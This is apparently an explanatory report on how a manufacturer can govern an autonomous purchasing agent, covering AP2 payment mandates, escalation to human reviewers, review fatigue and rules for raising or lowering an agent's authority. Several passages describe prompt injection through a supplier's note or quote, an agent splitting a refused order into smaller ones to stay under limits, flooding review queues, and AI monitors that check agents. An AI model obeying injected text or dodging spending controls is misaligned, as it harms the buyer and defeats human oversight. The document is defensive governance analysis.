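1. On Monday, the agent drafts the open mandates. The approval screen shows the limits to the purchasing manager, who approves them. The mandates include the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature and prevents a different agent from using the mandates.
2. On Wednesday, the agent puts together the order, and the supplier signs a statement of the goods and the price.
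3. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for $1,200. Both contain a hash of the supplier's statement, a code that changes if the statement does. The agent signs them.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and the payment constraints, then releases a payment credential.
5. The supplier receives the credential and the checkout mandates. It checks that the order matches the statement it signed and meets the checkout constraints.
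6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and processes the payment.

The supplier and the payment side then return signed receipts, which may later serve as evidence in a dispute.

The supplier therefore checks the goods and the credential provider checks the payment. The supplier does not normally receive the open payment mandate, so it does not learn that the agent may spend up to $5,000. This protects the buyer, because a supplier that knew the cap might raise its price to just below $5,000.

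### The manufacturer's limits as a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives a rule for testing each kind of constraint. The manufacturer could write its limits like this.

| Limit | AP2 constraint | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per order | Amount range | Maximum of 500,000 cents, in US dollars |
| $25,000 in total | Budget | Maximum of $25,000, in US dollars |
| More than one order | Agent recurrence | On demand |
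| Existing suppliers only | Allowed payees | Each supplier's name and unique identifier |
| One week | Expiry date on the mandate | End of Sunday |

The recurrence setting controls how far apart payments must be. Someone setting a weekly cap could easily choose "weekly" by mistake, which would limit the agent to one payment a week.

The budget limits total spending under the mandate and has no period, so a weekly cap requires a person to approve a new mandate every week. The cap then resets on a fixed day, and an agent with a fault that lasts 28 days can still spend five weekly budgets. If the manager approves the next mandate on Friday, the agent will have two budgets over the weekend. The manufacturer could prevent this overlap by adding an execution-date constraint, which stops payments under the new mandate from going out before Monday.

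The units also need care. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, yet one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. The budget example, 1,000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the manufacturer entered its weekly budget of $25,000 as 2,500,000 cents and the verifier read the number as dollars, the agent would have $2.5 million to spend.

An amount counts against the budget as soon as the verifier approves it, even if the payment will execute later. This suits a buyer with 30-day payment terms, but AP2 is designed for an online checkout with a payment attached. According to the AP2 project's overview, the initial version supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, and real-time bank transfers are future work. Many manufacturers pay their suppliers by bank transfer, so they may have to wait until AP2 supports it.

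None of these payment constraints controls what the agent buys. It could order a $4,000 coffee machine from an approved supplier. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows the open checkout mandate to restrict the goods to a list of acceptable items, with a required quantity of each. This works for an instruction such as "buy 40 bearings of either of these two types". But the agent has to buy everything on the list in a single order, so the constraint does not suit a week of unpredictable purchases.

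AP2 also makes checkout mandates hard to reuse. An agent may use the same open mandate for several orders only if the mandate has a recurrence constraint, which AP2 provides for payments but not for checkouts. On a strict reading, a person would have to sign a new open checkout mandate for every order, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegation. AP2 lets users define their own constraints, but the supplier's software would then have to support them.

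### What the mandate leaves to the company

A signature cannot track cumulative spending, so to enforce the $25,000 budget, a verifier has to record every payment under the mandate and add each new one to the total. If the manufacturer pays some suppliers through one provider and some through another, and each provider keeps its own count, the agent could spend $25,000 through each. The manufacturer can avoid this by naming a single payment method in the mandate.

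A payment in euros also fails against a limit in dollars, because AP2 does not convert currencies. The manufacturer could split its weekly budget into mandates for $20,000 and €4,000, a total of $24,480 with the euro at $1.12. But the agent could not move unused money between them, so a few large orders in euros might need approval even in a week when total spending was low.

The amount range also covers only the payment to the supplier, not freight and duty paid to others, so the manufacturer's own policy service has to add up the landed cost before the agent uses the mandate.

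Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one agent to another. If the purchasing agent asks a helper to buy fasteners, the helper cannot sign under the existing mandate, because the mandate names the purchasing agent's key. The helper can search for fasteners and leave the purchasing agent to sign. If the helper gets its own mandate, the company should deduct the helper's budget from the purchasing agent's.

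AP2 also has no way to escalate an order. The supplier and the credential provider either accept a mandate or reject it with an error, and neither knows which manager to ask. The manufacturer therefore needs the policy service even if all its suppliers use AP2. The service can stop a $7,200 order and send it to a manager, who can approve the closed mandates for that order in person.

### Approving one large payment

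Blackburn and colleagues show how a company can approve a $7,200 order without changing the agent's standing authority. If a manager instead raised the agent's cap to $7,200, the order would go through, but the agent could then place more orders of that size, and the manager might forget to lower the cap afterward.

In their example, a finance director named Jane may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver for anything above $25,000. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the agent may not pass this authority on. When a $3,800 invoice arrives from an approved supplier, the agent pays it without asking anyone.

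The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. It may prepare this payment but not make it. The software checks the supplier and its account details, reserves the money, and sends the exact payment to Jane and the second approver for approval. Once both approve, the software checks everything again and issues a single-use permission. The same $5,000 and $25,000 limits apply to the agent's next proposal.

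This works because the $50,000 payment relies on the approvers' authority, not the agent's, so a person cannot approve more than their own limit allows. If the manufacturer's maintenance supervisor may approve only $5,000, the software should reject their approval of a $7,200 order.

The manufacturer would still have to decide whether the $7,200 counts towards the agent's $25,000 weekly cap. Counting it keeps the agent's total spending within the cap but may leave too little for routine orders. If the cap is meant to limit what the agent can spend without human review, a purchase that a manager has approved need not count. The company should decide this in advance and write the rule into the policy service, or the remaining budget will depend on who set up the software.

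In Blackburn and colleagues' design, the company changes the agent's limits by adding a new entry to the record and keeping the old one, so an auditor can find out what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. Their paper reports no tests of the design, but separating single approvals from standing limits does not depend on their product. A much simpler system could do the same with one table for the agent's limits and another for individual approvals.

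### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the authority behind it still exists. If the manager lowers the agent's cap to $2,000 on Wednesday, the signature on Monday's mandate remains valid, and a verifier that has not received the update will still accept a $5,000 payment. Blackburn and colleagues let the software rely on a recent copy of the authority records for small payments to known suppliers, but require a live check for new payees and large amounts. AP2 recommends making each open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long an outdated mandate can do harm.

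A signature also does not prove that the purchase was sensible. If the agent orders 160 bearings instead of 40, the $4,800 order is within the amount range, the supplier is on the list, and the remaining budget may easily cover it. The supplier signs an accurate statement of the order, the agent signs the closed mandates, and every check passes. The same would happen if a misleading catalogue page led the agent to pay 20% too much.

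The AP2 project's overview describes mandates as proof of what the user intended and says that they address agent errors. That is fair when a person has seen and approved the final order, but in autonomous use the person has approved only a set of limits, and many bad purchases fit within them. The limits themselves may also be wrong, because the agent drafts them and the manager may not read them closely. Aviv and colleagues similarly conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

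Aviv and colleagues, Lan and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues have all reported security weaknesses in AP2 or in systems built on it. Their proposed defences include tying each mandate to one task and one supplier, accepting each closed mandate only once, and showing people the exact limits before they sign. Lan and colleagues studied AP2 before version 0.2 added protection against the reuse of mandates. Jiang and colleagues proved that their repairs work in mathematical models of the protocols, but a company would still need to test its own software.

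A check for unusual quantities in the policy service could have stopped the order for 160 bearings, which better signatures would not have done. Some errors would still get through. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot help when an authorised person is deceived about what an invoice is for. If the supervisor typed 160 in the original request, the agent would be following its instructions, and only someone who knew the machine would see the mistake.

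## What happens after an agent escalates

When the manufacturer's agent proposes a $7,200 steel order, the policy service can stop it, but a person, usually in between other work, has to decide whether the factory needs the steel.

### From suspension to decision

The service first suspends the order, reserves the money and saves what it needs to resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists what to save as the exact contents of the request, a checkpoint of the agent's work, and a token that identifies the request if the software sends it twice. Without these, the agent would have to rebuild the order after approval and might build a different one.

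The order then goes to a manager who is authorized to approve $7,200 and did not request the steel. The manager can approve, refuse or change it. In *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents that uses purchasing as its main example, a changed order goes through the checks again. A manager who switches to a cheaper supplier may not know that the supplier is missing from the company's list. If the manager refuses the order, the agent makes a new plan, so it needs to know the reason. Otherwise it may split the same purchase into two orders of $3,600.

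### What the reviewer sees

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, drawn from email, cloud documents and procurement. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the request alone did not reveal. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

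Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

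Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped, because with only 20 people per screen the data are also compatible with no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two screens.

For the steel, the screen should show the supervisor's original request, the exact order, the rule that stopped it, and alternatives such as a smaller quantity or a later delivery. It could also show that the agent bought $4,000 of the same steel last Thursday, so this order would bring the total to $11,200. A manager who sees only "$7,200, approved supplier" has no reason to suspect a duplicate.

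Managers should perhaps see the agent's recommendation last. People rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Managers could first enter the quantity they think sensible, then compare it with the agent's. This takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for large orders. A more helpful display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's work made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

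### If nobody answers

The example in *SARC* suspends purchase orders of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses them if nobody decides in that time. If the software approved them instead, orders would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers were overloaded. A faulty agent could cause this by sending more orders than reviewers could read in time.

Approval by default can also happen by accident. Oracle's support note *PO Change Order Is Auto-approved After It Is Escalated and Expired* describes purchasing software that approved order changes when the escalated requests expired, although it should have rejected them. Such a change could double the quantity on an order that had already passed the cap.

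Contract law treats silence between buyers and sellers similarly. Under Article 18 of the UN sales convention, as quoted in a digest by the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL, silence does not in itself amount to acceptance. Inside a company, silence might reasonably count as consent to something cheap and easy to undo, such as extending a free hold on stock. But if the company is content for the agent to do that without anyone reading the request, it could give the agent an execution right instead.

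Refusing an urgent order also does harm, so a second person should see the request before it expires. SAP's Ariba purchasing software sends an unanswered request to the approver's supervisor after 14 days by default, according to SAP's *Utilizing Additional Features*. Amazon Business holds prices and stock for seven days and then cancels the cart, according to its *Approving Requests* (2025). If a company used both timings, the cart would be cancelled seven days before the request reached the supervisor.

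The manufacturer should instead set its approval deadlines by working backwards from the supplier's. If the steel quote expires at 5 p.m., the manager might have until noon to decide and a deputy until 4 p.m. If neither answers, the service refuses the order, releases the reserved money and notifies the supervisor who requested the steel.

### Checking again before the order goes out

The price a manager sees when approving an order may be out of date. Amazon Business (2019) lets customers set rules for changes that occur while an order awaits approval in their own purchasing systems. For example, a customer can drop an item if its price rises by more than 20%, or accept whatever quantity is left. In Amazon Business' *Using order safeguards*, a $10 pack of pencils with a 20% tolerance can be bought for up to $12.

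The same tolerance would let the $7,200 steel order rise to $8,640, more than a manager with an $8,000 limit can approve. An approval that states a maximum in dollars, say $7,400, is safer. Partial deliveries need a rule too, since 30 bearings may be useless for a machine that takes 40.

The service should repeat its usual checks and also confirm that the factory still needs the steel, because a supervisor who has waited three days may have bought it elsewhere.

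### How many reviews people can handle

A larger company's agents might place 10,000 orders a month. If they escalate 5% of those orders and each review takes eight minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a month. If they escalate 20%, the reviews take about 267 hours. The table assumes one full-time reviewer who works 160 hours a month.

| Share escalated | Reviews a month | Hours needed | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait before a review starts |
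|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 67 | 42% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 1,000 | 133 | 83% | 40 minutes |
| 11.5% | 1,150 | 153 | 96% | 3 hours |
| 20% | 2,000 | 267 | 167% | Keeps growing |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula. If *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up,

*average wait = s × u / (1 − u)*

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. It counts only working hours, so a three-hour wait can easily run into the next day. As a reviewer gets busier, the wait rises slowly at first and then very fast, because the reviewer has less spare time to clear a backlog.

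If 20% of orders are escalated, one reviewer finishes 1,200 a month and the backlog grows by 800 a month. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to about 18 minutes, though both would spend 83% of their time on approvals. Without a second reviewer, the first could keep up only by spending less than five minutes on each order, which is probably what would happen in practice. Even the eight minutes assumed here is optimistic for difficult orders. The $40 review in the basic cost rule takes half an hour, and at that pace, escalating even 5% of orders would require 250 hours of review a month.

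*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves in a mathematical model that the best escalation threshold rises with the backlog, because every order sent to a busy reviewer delays the others. The threshold should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, but that sends more orders to reviewers who are already short of time. Past a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no threshold can control both errors and the queue. In another model, from *Queue & AI* (2026), a congested team does best to check fewer AI drafts and spend less time on each.

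If the threshold rises with the backlog, anyone who can flood the queue can get more orders through without review. The company could let the threshold move for ordinary price reviews but keep fixed rules for sanctions matches and new suppliers.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a manager might mistakenly approve 160 bearings because the agent recommended them, or overlook a changed delivery address because no warning appeared.

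How often people follow wrong advice depends on the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) tested only wrong advice, which 9.0% of members of the public followed, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving an order takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, managers have a reason to approve. Letting them pick a reason for refusal from a short list would make refusing nearly as easy.

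Most data on how people approve agents' requests come from programming, where a developer decides whether an agent may run a command. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone do not prove that developers are careless.

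Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative.

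People also switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval.

Reviewers' attention can decline over months as well as hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less.

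None of these studies measures how many bad purchase orders a manager catches. Hossain and colleagues come closest because they included procurement, but half of the requests in their study were bad. A manager who sees one bad order in fifty is more like Anthropic's testers, and may be just as inattentive. But a manager reads far fewer requests than a programmer and can spend minutes on each.

### When reviewers miss errors

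The basic cost rule assumed that a reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d*, and the agent gets a fraction *e* of its orders wrong, a review prevents an average loss of *d* × *e* × *L*. Asking is then worth its cost *c* when

*L* > *c* / (*d* × *e*)

If a review costs $40 and the error rate is 2%, the threshold is $2,000 for a reviewer who catches every error and $4,000 for one who catches half. The other catch rates below come from the experiments, so they only illustrate what might happen in purchasing.

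| Reviewer | Errors caught | Ask when a wrong order would lose more than |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $2,000 |
| Volunteers who saw the combined effect | 75.8% | $2,640 |
| Catches half | 50% | $4,000 |
| Volunteers who saw a short description | 45% | $4,440 |
| Testers approving coding commands | 13.6% | $14,700 |

Raising the escalation threshold does not make the orders below it safer. If a wrong $10,000 order is a total loss, a 2% error rate means an expected loss of $200 per order. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves about $27 of that, which is less than the review costs. The company should then improve its reviews or have staff buy such items themselves, because letting the agent place these orders without review would still lose an average of $200 per order.

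Even with the best screen, the volunteers also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal cost the manufacturer $100 in delay and rework, the average cost of a review would increase by about $14, and the threshold would rise from $2,640 to about $3,550.

### Alternatives to reviewing each order

Escalating fewer orders can catch more errors if it keeps reviewers alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system escalated all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact escalation rate that worked best in it means little. The company also has to choose the right escalations to drop, such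 as the monthly steel batch that the agent gets wrong once in a thousand times.

A manager could also review a week's orders in one batch. Duplicates and split orders are easier to spot side by side, and people may take a broader decision more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of single permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot errors. However, urgent orders have to wait for the batch, and a manager can approve fifty orders with one click without reading any of them. Batch review therefore suits routine stock with long delivery times.

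Checking a random sample of orders after they go out delays nothing. Checking 2% of 10,000 orders takes about 27 hours a month. If a fault affects 50 orders, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If reviewers catch half of the bad orders they see, the chance that somebody notices the fault is about 40%. A single bad order has only a 2% chance of being sampled, and by then the company may be unable to cancel it. Sampling works best for cheap, repeated purchases. It can also be used to check reviewers' decisions. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, and rotating reviewers.

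A second AI can check every order. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It reads the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In earlier tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, 10,000 orders a month would produce 40 false alarms, which would take people about five hours to review. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

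*SARC* advises against using one language model to check another, because the check is then as unpredictable as the agent, and two similar models may share blind spots. AI reviewers can also flag too much correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving them a detailed record of another model's work reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In a purchasing system, those false alarms would go back to the people whose workload the second AI was supposed to reduce.

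Ordinary software can block some harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where data came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions, without calling a language model. In 120 attacks on one agent, the monitor reduced the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor and 104 without it.

For the manufacturer, a second AI would be most useful on orders that the fixed rules already allow, which nobody would otherwise check. It could stop the order for 160 bearings and ask a person about it, but it should not be able to release the $7,200 steel order. The company can use Anthropic's method to find out how well its managers review such orders. Each month it would put a few faulty test orders in the queue, make sure the software cannot send them, and count how many the managers refuse.

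## Raising and lowering an agent's authority

Suppose that for three months the manufacturer's managers have approved every order the agent escalated, and their responses to faulty test orders suggest that they read what they approve. The company might now raise the agent's $5,000 cap, but it needs a rule for how much evidence justifies a higher cap and another for when to lower it.

### Ladders of autonomy

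Several frameworks rank agents by level, but they measure different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures how much the user has to do. It defines five user roles and treats the choice of role as a design decision. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil rank agents by how much freedom the company allows them, from A1 to A5.

| Level | The user's role, in Feng and colleagues | What the company allows, in Zheng and colleagues |
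|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A1, "hands on": the agent does single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | A2, "instructions on": the agent only advises |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision |
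| 4 | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent | A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits in advance and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Observer: watches, and can only switch the agent off | A5, "mind off": people set policy, and the agent decides within it |

The same number can therefore mean different things. The manufacturer's agent buys alone up to $5,000 and escalates larger orders, which puts it at about level 4 on Feng and colleagues' ladder. On the ExxonMobil ladder, its level depends on the goods. At A3, a person must approve an action unless somebody can reverse it or limit the damage. An A3 agent could therefore buy a $900 box of returnable bearings alone, but it would need A4 to do the same with a $900 part that the supplier cuts to order. Neither ladder sets levels by dollar amount, so raising the cap from $5,000 to $50,000 might not change the agent's level.

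Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay between A1 and A3. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help in stages until it succeeded often enough. The test would measure how much help a purchasing agent needs, but not what its mistakes would cost.

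### Why one number is not enough

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a written Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so a company that used the same agent for purchasing and customer service would write two. Each has seven sections, which the manufacturer might fill in like this.

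| Section | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Reorders maintenance parts; does not negotiate contracts |
| B. Operating context | The parts database, the existing suppliers, one country |
| C. Authority and consequential events | $5,000 per order and $25,000 per week; never changes bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The policy service that checks each order |
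| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the record the agent needs for a higher cap |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | The order for 160 bearings instead of 40, and what the company changed afterwards |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | The purchasing manager's approval, and the date of the next review |

The profile separates autonomy, or how freely the agent chooses its own steps, from authority, or what it may do in other systems. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may ask for feedback before it acts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also uses two scales, and notes that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. *Characterizing AI Agents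 for Alignment and Governance* (2025) characterizes agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the outside world), goal complexity and generality.

Setting limits separately for each dimension of authority matters most when a company wants to give an agent more of it. The manufacturer could let its agent spend more per order, use new suppliers, or buy chemicals as well as bearings. A clean record with bearings is decent evidence for raising the cap on bearings but poor evidence for letting the agent buy solvents. If the company used a single autonomy level, raising it from 3 to 4 would expand all of these permissions at once.

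But a detailed profile takes work, and Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. The World Economic Forum says companies can write less for low-risk experiments. The manufacturer could keep one profile for the agent and use it to set a separate authority tier, or level of standing authority, for each type of purchase.

### A rule for promotion and demotion

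Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, spell out how an agent could move between tiers. Both work for the software company Pheo. In their design, each skill has its own tier, so the manufacturer's agent could reorder bearings alone while a person still checked every substitute part it suggested. There are four tiers:

1. **Observe.** The agent watches how people do the work and produces nothing.
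2. **Sandbox.** It drafts orders that stay inside a test area, and a person reviews all of them.
3. **Draft.** It prepares real orders, and a person approves each one before it goes out.
4. **Autonomous.** It places orders itself while software monitors the results.

The move from observing to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation. For later moves, the system groups the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ*, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. If *t* is the current window, the agent moves up only when

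*ρ(t)* < *ρ(t − 3)* and *ρ(t)* ≤ *limit* and *quality test passed* and *person authorises*

The quality test applies only if the company has a validated way to score outputs. It requires a set share of the outputs in the window to reach a minimum score.

Suppose the manufacturer uses windows of 50 orders and a limit of 5%, and has no scoring tool. Over four windows, people correct 6, 4, 3 and 2 orders. The correction rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, so the agent may move up once the purchasing manager authorises it and the system records the decision.

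Read literally, the requirement to improve would prevent a perfect agent from ever moving up, because a correction rate of zero in all four windows cannot fall. The manufacturer could drop this requirement for agents already well below the limit. The windows also need to be large, because two corrections in 50 orders are compatible with a long-run correction rate of up to about 12%.

The system automatically demotes a skill when the correction rate passes a set threshold, or when requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To move back up, the agent has to meet the promotion rule again and get a new authorisation.

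*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise suggests that demotion may be faster than promotion. This makes sense because an unnecessary demotion adds some reviews, while a late one lets bad orders through. A sensitive trigger can still demote an agent unnecessarily. If the manufacturer demoted its agent whenever people corrected more than 5% of a 50-order window, an agent with a true correction rate of 2% would be demoted in about 8% of windows. Over ten windows, it would more likely than not be demoted at least once. A minimum waiting period between changes would at least stop the agent from moving up and down every few weeks.

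The correction rate can rise because the agent has got worse, but Weber and Taneja also list changes in how the experts work and in the scoring criteria as possible causes. For example, if the purchasing manager starts to prefer a local supplier, corrections will rise until somebody updates the agent's instructions.

A falling correction rate can also mislead, because reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend planting test cases to test for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests another warning sign, when people approve more of the agent's work unchanged but later reverse more of it. The problem is worst in the top tier, where nobody routinely looks at the orders. Unless the manufacturer keeps auditing a sample, the correction rate will fall towards zero however badly the agent buys.

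Nobody appears to have tested this promotion rule. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot, but it measured the quality of answers rather than whether the rule promotes the right agents. One language model wrote professional advice and another scored it, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned an expert's materials into guidance for the model. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The paper leaves each company to choose the window size and the correction limit.

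### What a clean record proves

Suppose people check *n* of the agent's orders and find no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Error rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time are implausible, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

3/*n*

This approximation is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

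Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the exact version to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals cannot rule out an error rate of 25.9%, so they cannot distinguish an excellent agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is not the chance that the next action will be wrong, which Taneja and Weber put at 8.3% under a simple assumption.

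If a wrong order is a total loss and a review costs $40, the manufacturer's $5,000 cap is justified only if the agent's error rate is at most 0.8%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 375 orders without an error. At 90% confidence, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses in its tests of simulated robots, it would still take about 290. In general, the number of error-free orders needed for 95% confidence is about 3*L*/*c*, where *L* is the loss from a wrong order and *c* is the cost of a review. The last column of the table below assumes a plausible number of orders of each size.

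| Loss from a wrong order | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean orders needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | 15 | Under a week, at 20 orders a week |
| $1,000 | 4% | 75 | About 8 weeks, at 10 a week |
| $5,000 | 0.8% | 375 | 75 weeks, at 5 a week |
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 29 years, at 1 a week |

The company cannot justify a large spending cap sooner by counting an agent's small orders. A $200 order is usually a repeat purchase of a stock item, while a $20,000 order may involve a custom specification, staged deliveries and a supplier with more to gain from cheating. An agent could handle thousands of $200 orders perfectly without facing any of these complications. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening authority one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each, and notes that some actions are too rare for an agent ever to earn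 more authority this way.

Even 375 orders is a minimum, because a single error raises the requirement to about 590. Taneja and Weber's system is stricter and resets the count to zero after a rejection, which can hold back good agents. An agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 31% chance of making at least one error in 375 orders, and would need about 455 approvals on average to complete 375 in a row without an error.

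The orders also have to be independent tests. If 375 orders were all for the same bearing, they would mainly show that the agent can buy that bearing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step within a task depends on the ones before it. Counting steps instead of orders would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch half, 375 apparently clean orders show only that the true error rate is below 1.6%, and the agent needs 750 to show that it is below 0.8%. Taneja and Weber add that the record covers orders a person checked, but promotion removes that person. They know of no way to correct for this difference using the record alone.

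Finally, some agents will pass by luck. If a company tested 100 skills whose error rates were all exactly at the limit, it would promote about five of them. Even an agent that deserves its promotion will still make mistakes. At an error rate of 0.8% and 20 orders a week, it places about eight wrong orders a year.

### Rare losses and deliberate attacks

Suppose an agent has a flaw that causes a $200,000 loss on one order in 2,000, for example because a wrong part damages the only furnace. That averages $100 per order, more than a review costs. Yet the agent has an 83% chance of completing 375 orders without such a loss. Ruling the flaw out would take about 6,000 clean orders.

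Deliberate attacks are even harder to find this way, because the attacker chooses when the error happens. A dishonest supplier could send honest quotes for a year and then hide an instruction in one of them. For this reason, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an agent's past success is evidence of its competence but not of its resistance to injected instructions.

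### When the evidence goes out of date

An agent's track record may no longer apply if the manufacturer switches to a new model. The new model may fail on orders that the old one handled well, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore limits a reliability certificate to the model versions and mix of tasks it was based on. Feng and colleagues would also require a new certificate when an agent's tools or surroundings change.

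The supplier market is part of those surroundings. An agent's good record from a period when every part was in stock does not show how it will buy in a shortage, when prices jump and unfamiliar sellers appear. A $5,000 cap requires 75 weeks at five large orders a week, so a company that changed its model every year would never complete them.

Starting again after every small change would be excessive, though. Zhang and Zhang suggest that whoever grants the authority should state in advance which changes leave it in force. Their list, adapted to purchasing, might look like this.

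| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Measure the agent's performance again before it buys alone |
| New tool, such as direct access to a supplier's ordering system | Work out what the agent can now do, and approve that separately |
| A helper agent | Give the helper a smaller limit, for its part of the task only |
| A move from comparing quotes to placing orders | Require a separate permission for the new stage |
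| A supplier's email saved in the agent's long-term memory | Keep track of where the text came from, and review large orders that rely on it |
| New approval rules or a change to the policy service | Stop purchases until somebody outside the agent's control approves the change |

A company can measure a new model partly by replaying old work. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically if replayed tests or live results get worse after an upgrade. The manufacturer could run its last 375 orders through a new model in far less than 75 weeks. The replay would use old prices and suppliers, so the manufacturer should then review live orders for some weeks.

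### Shadow running

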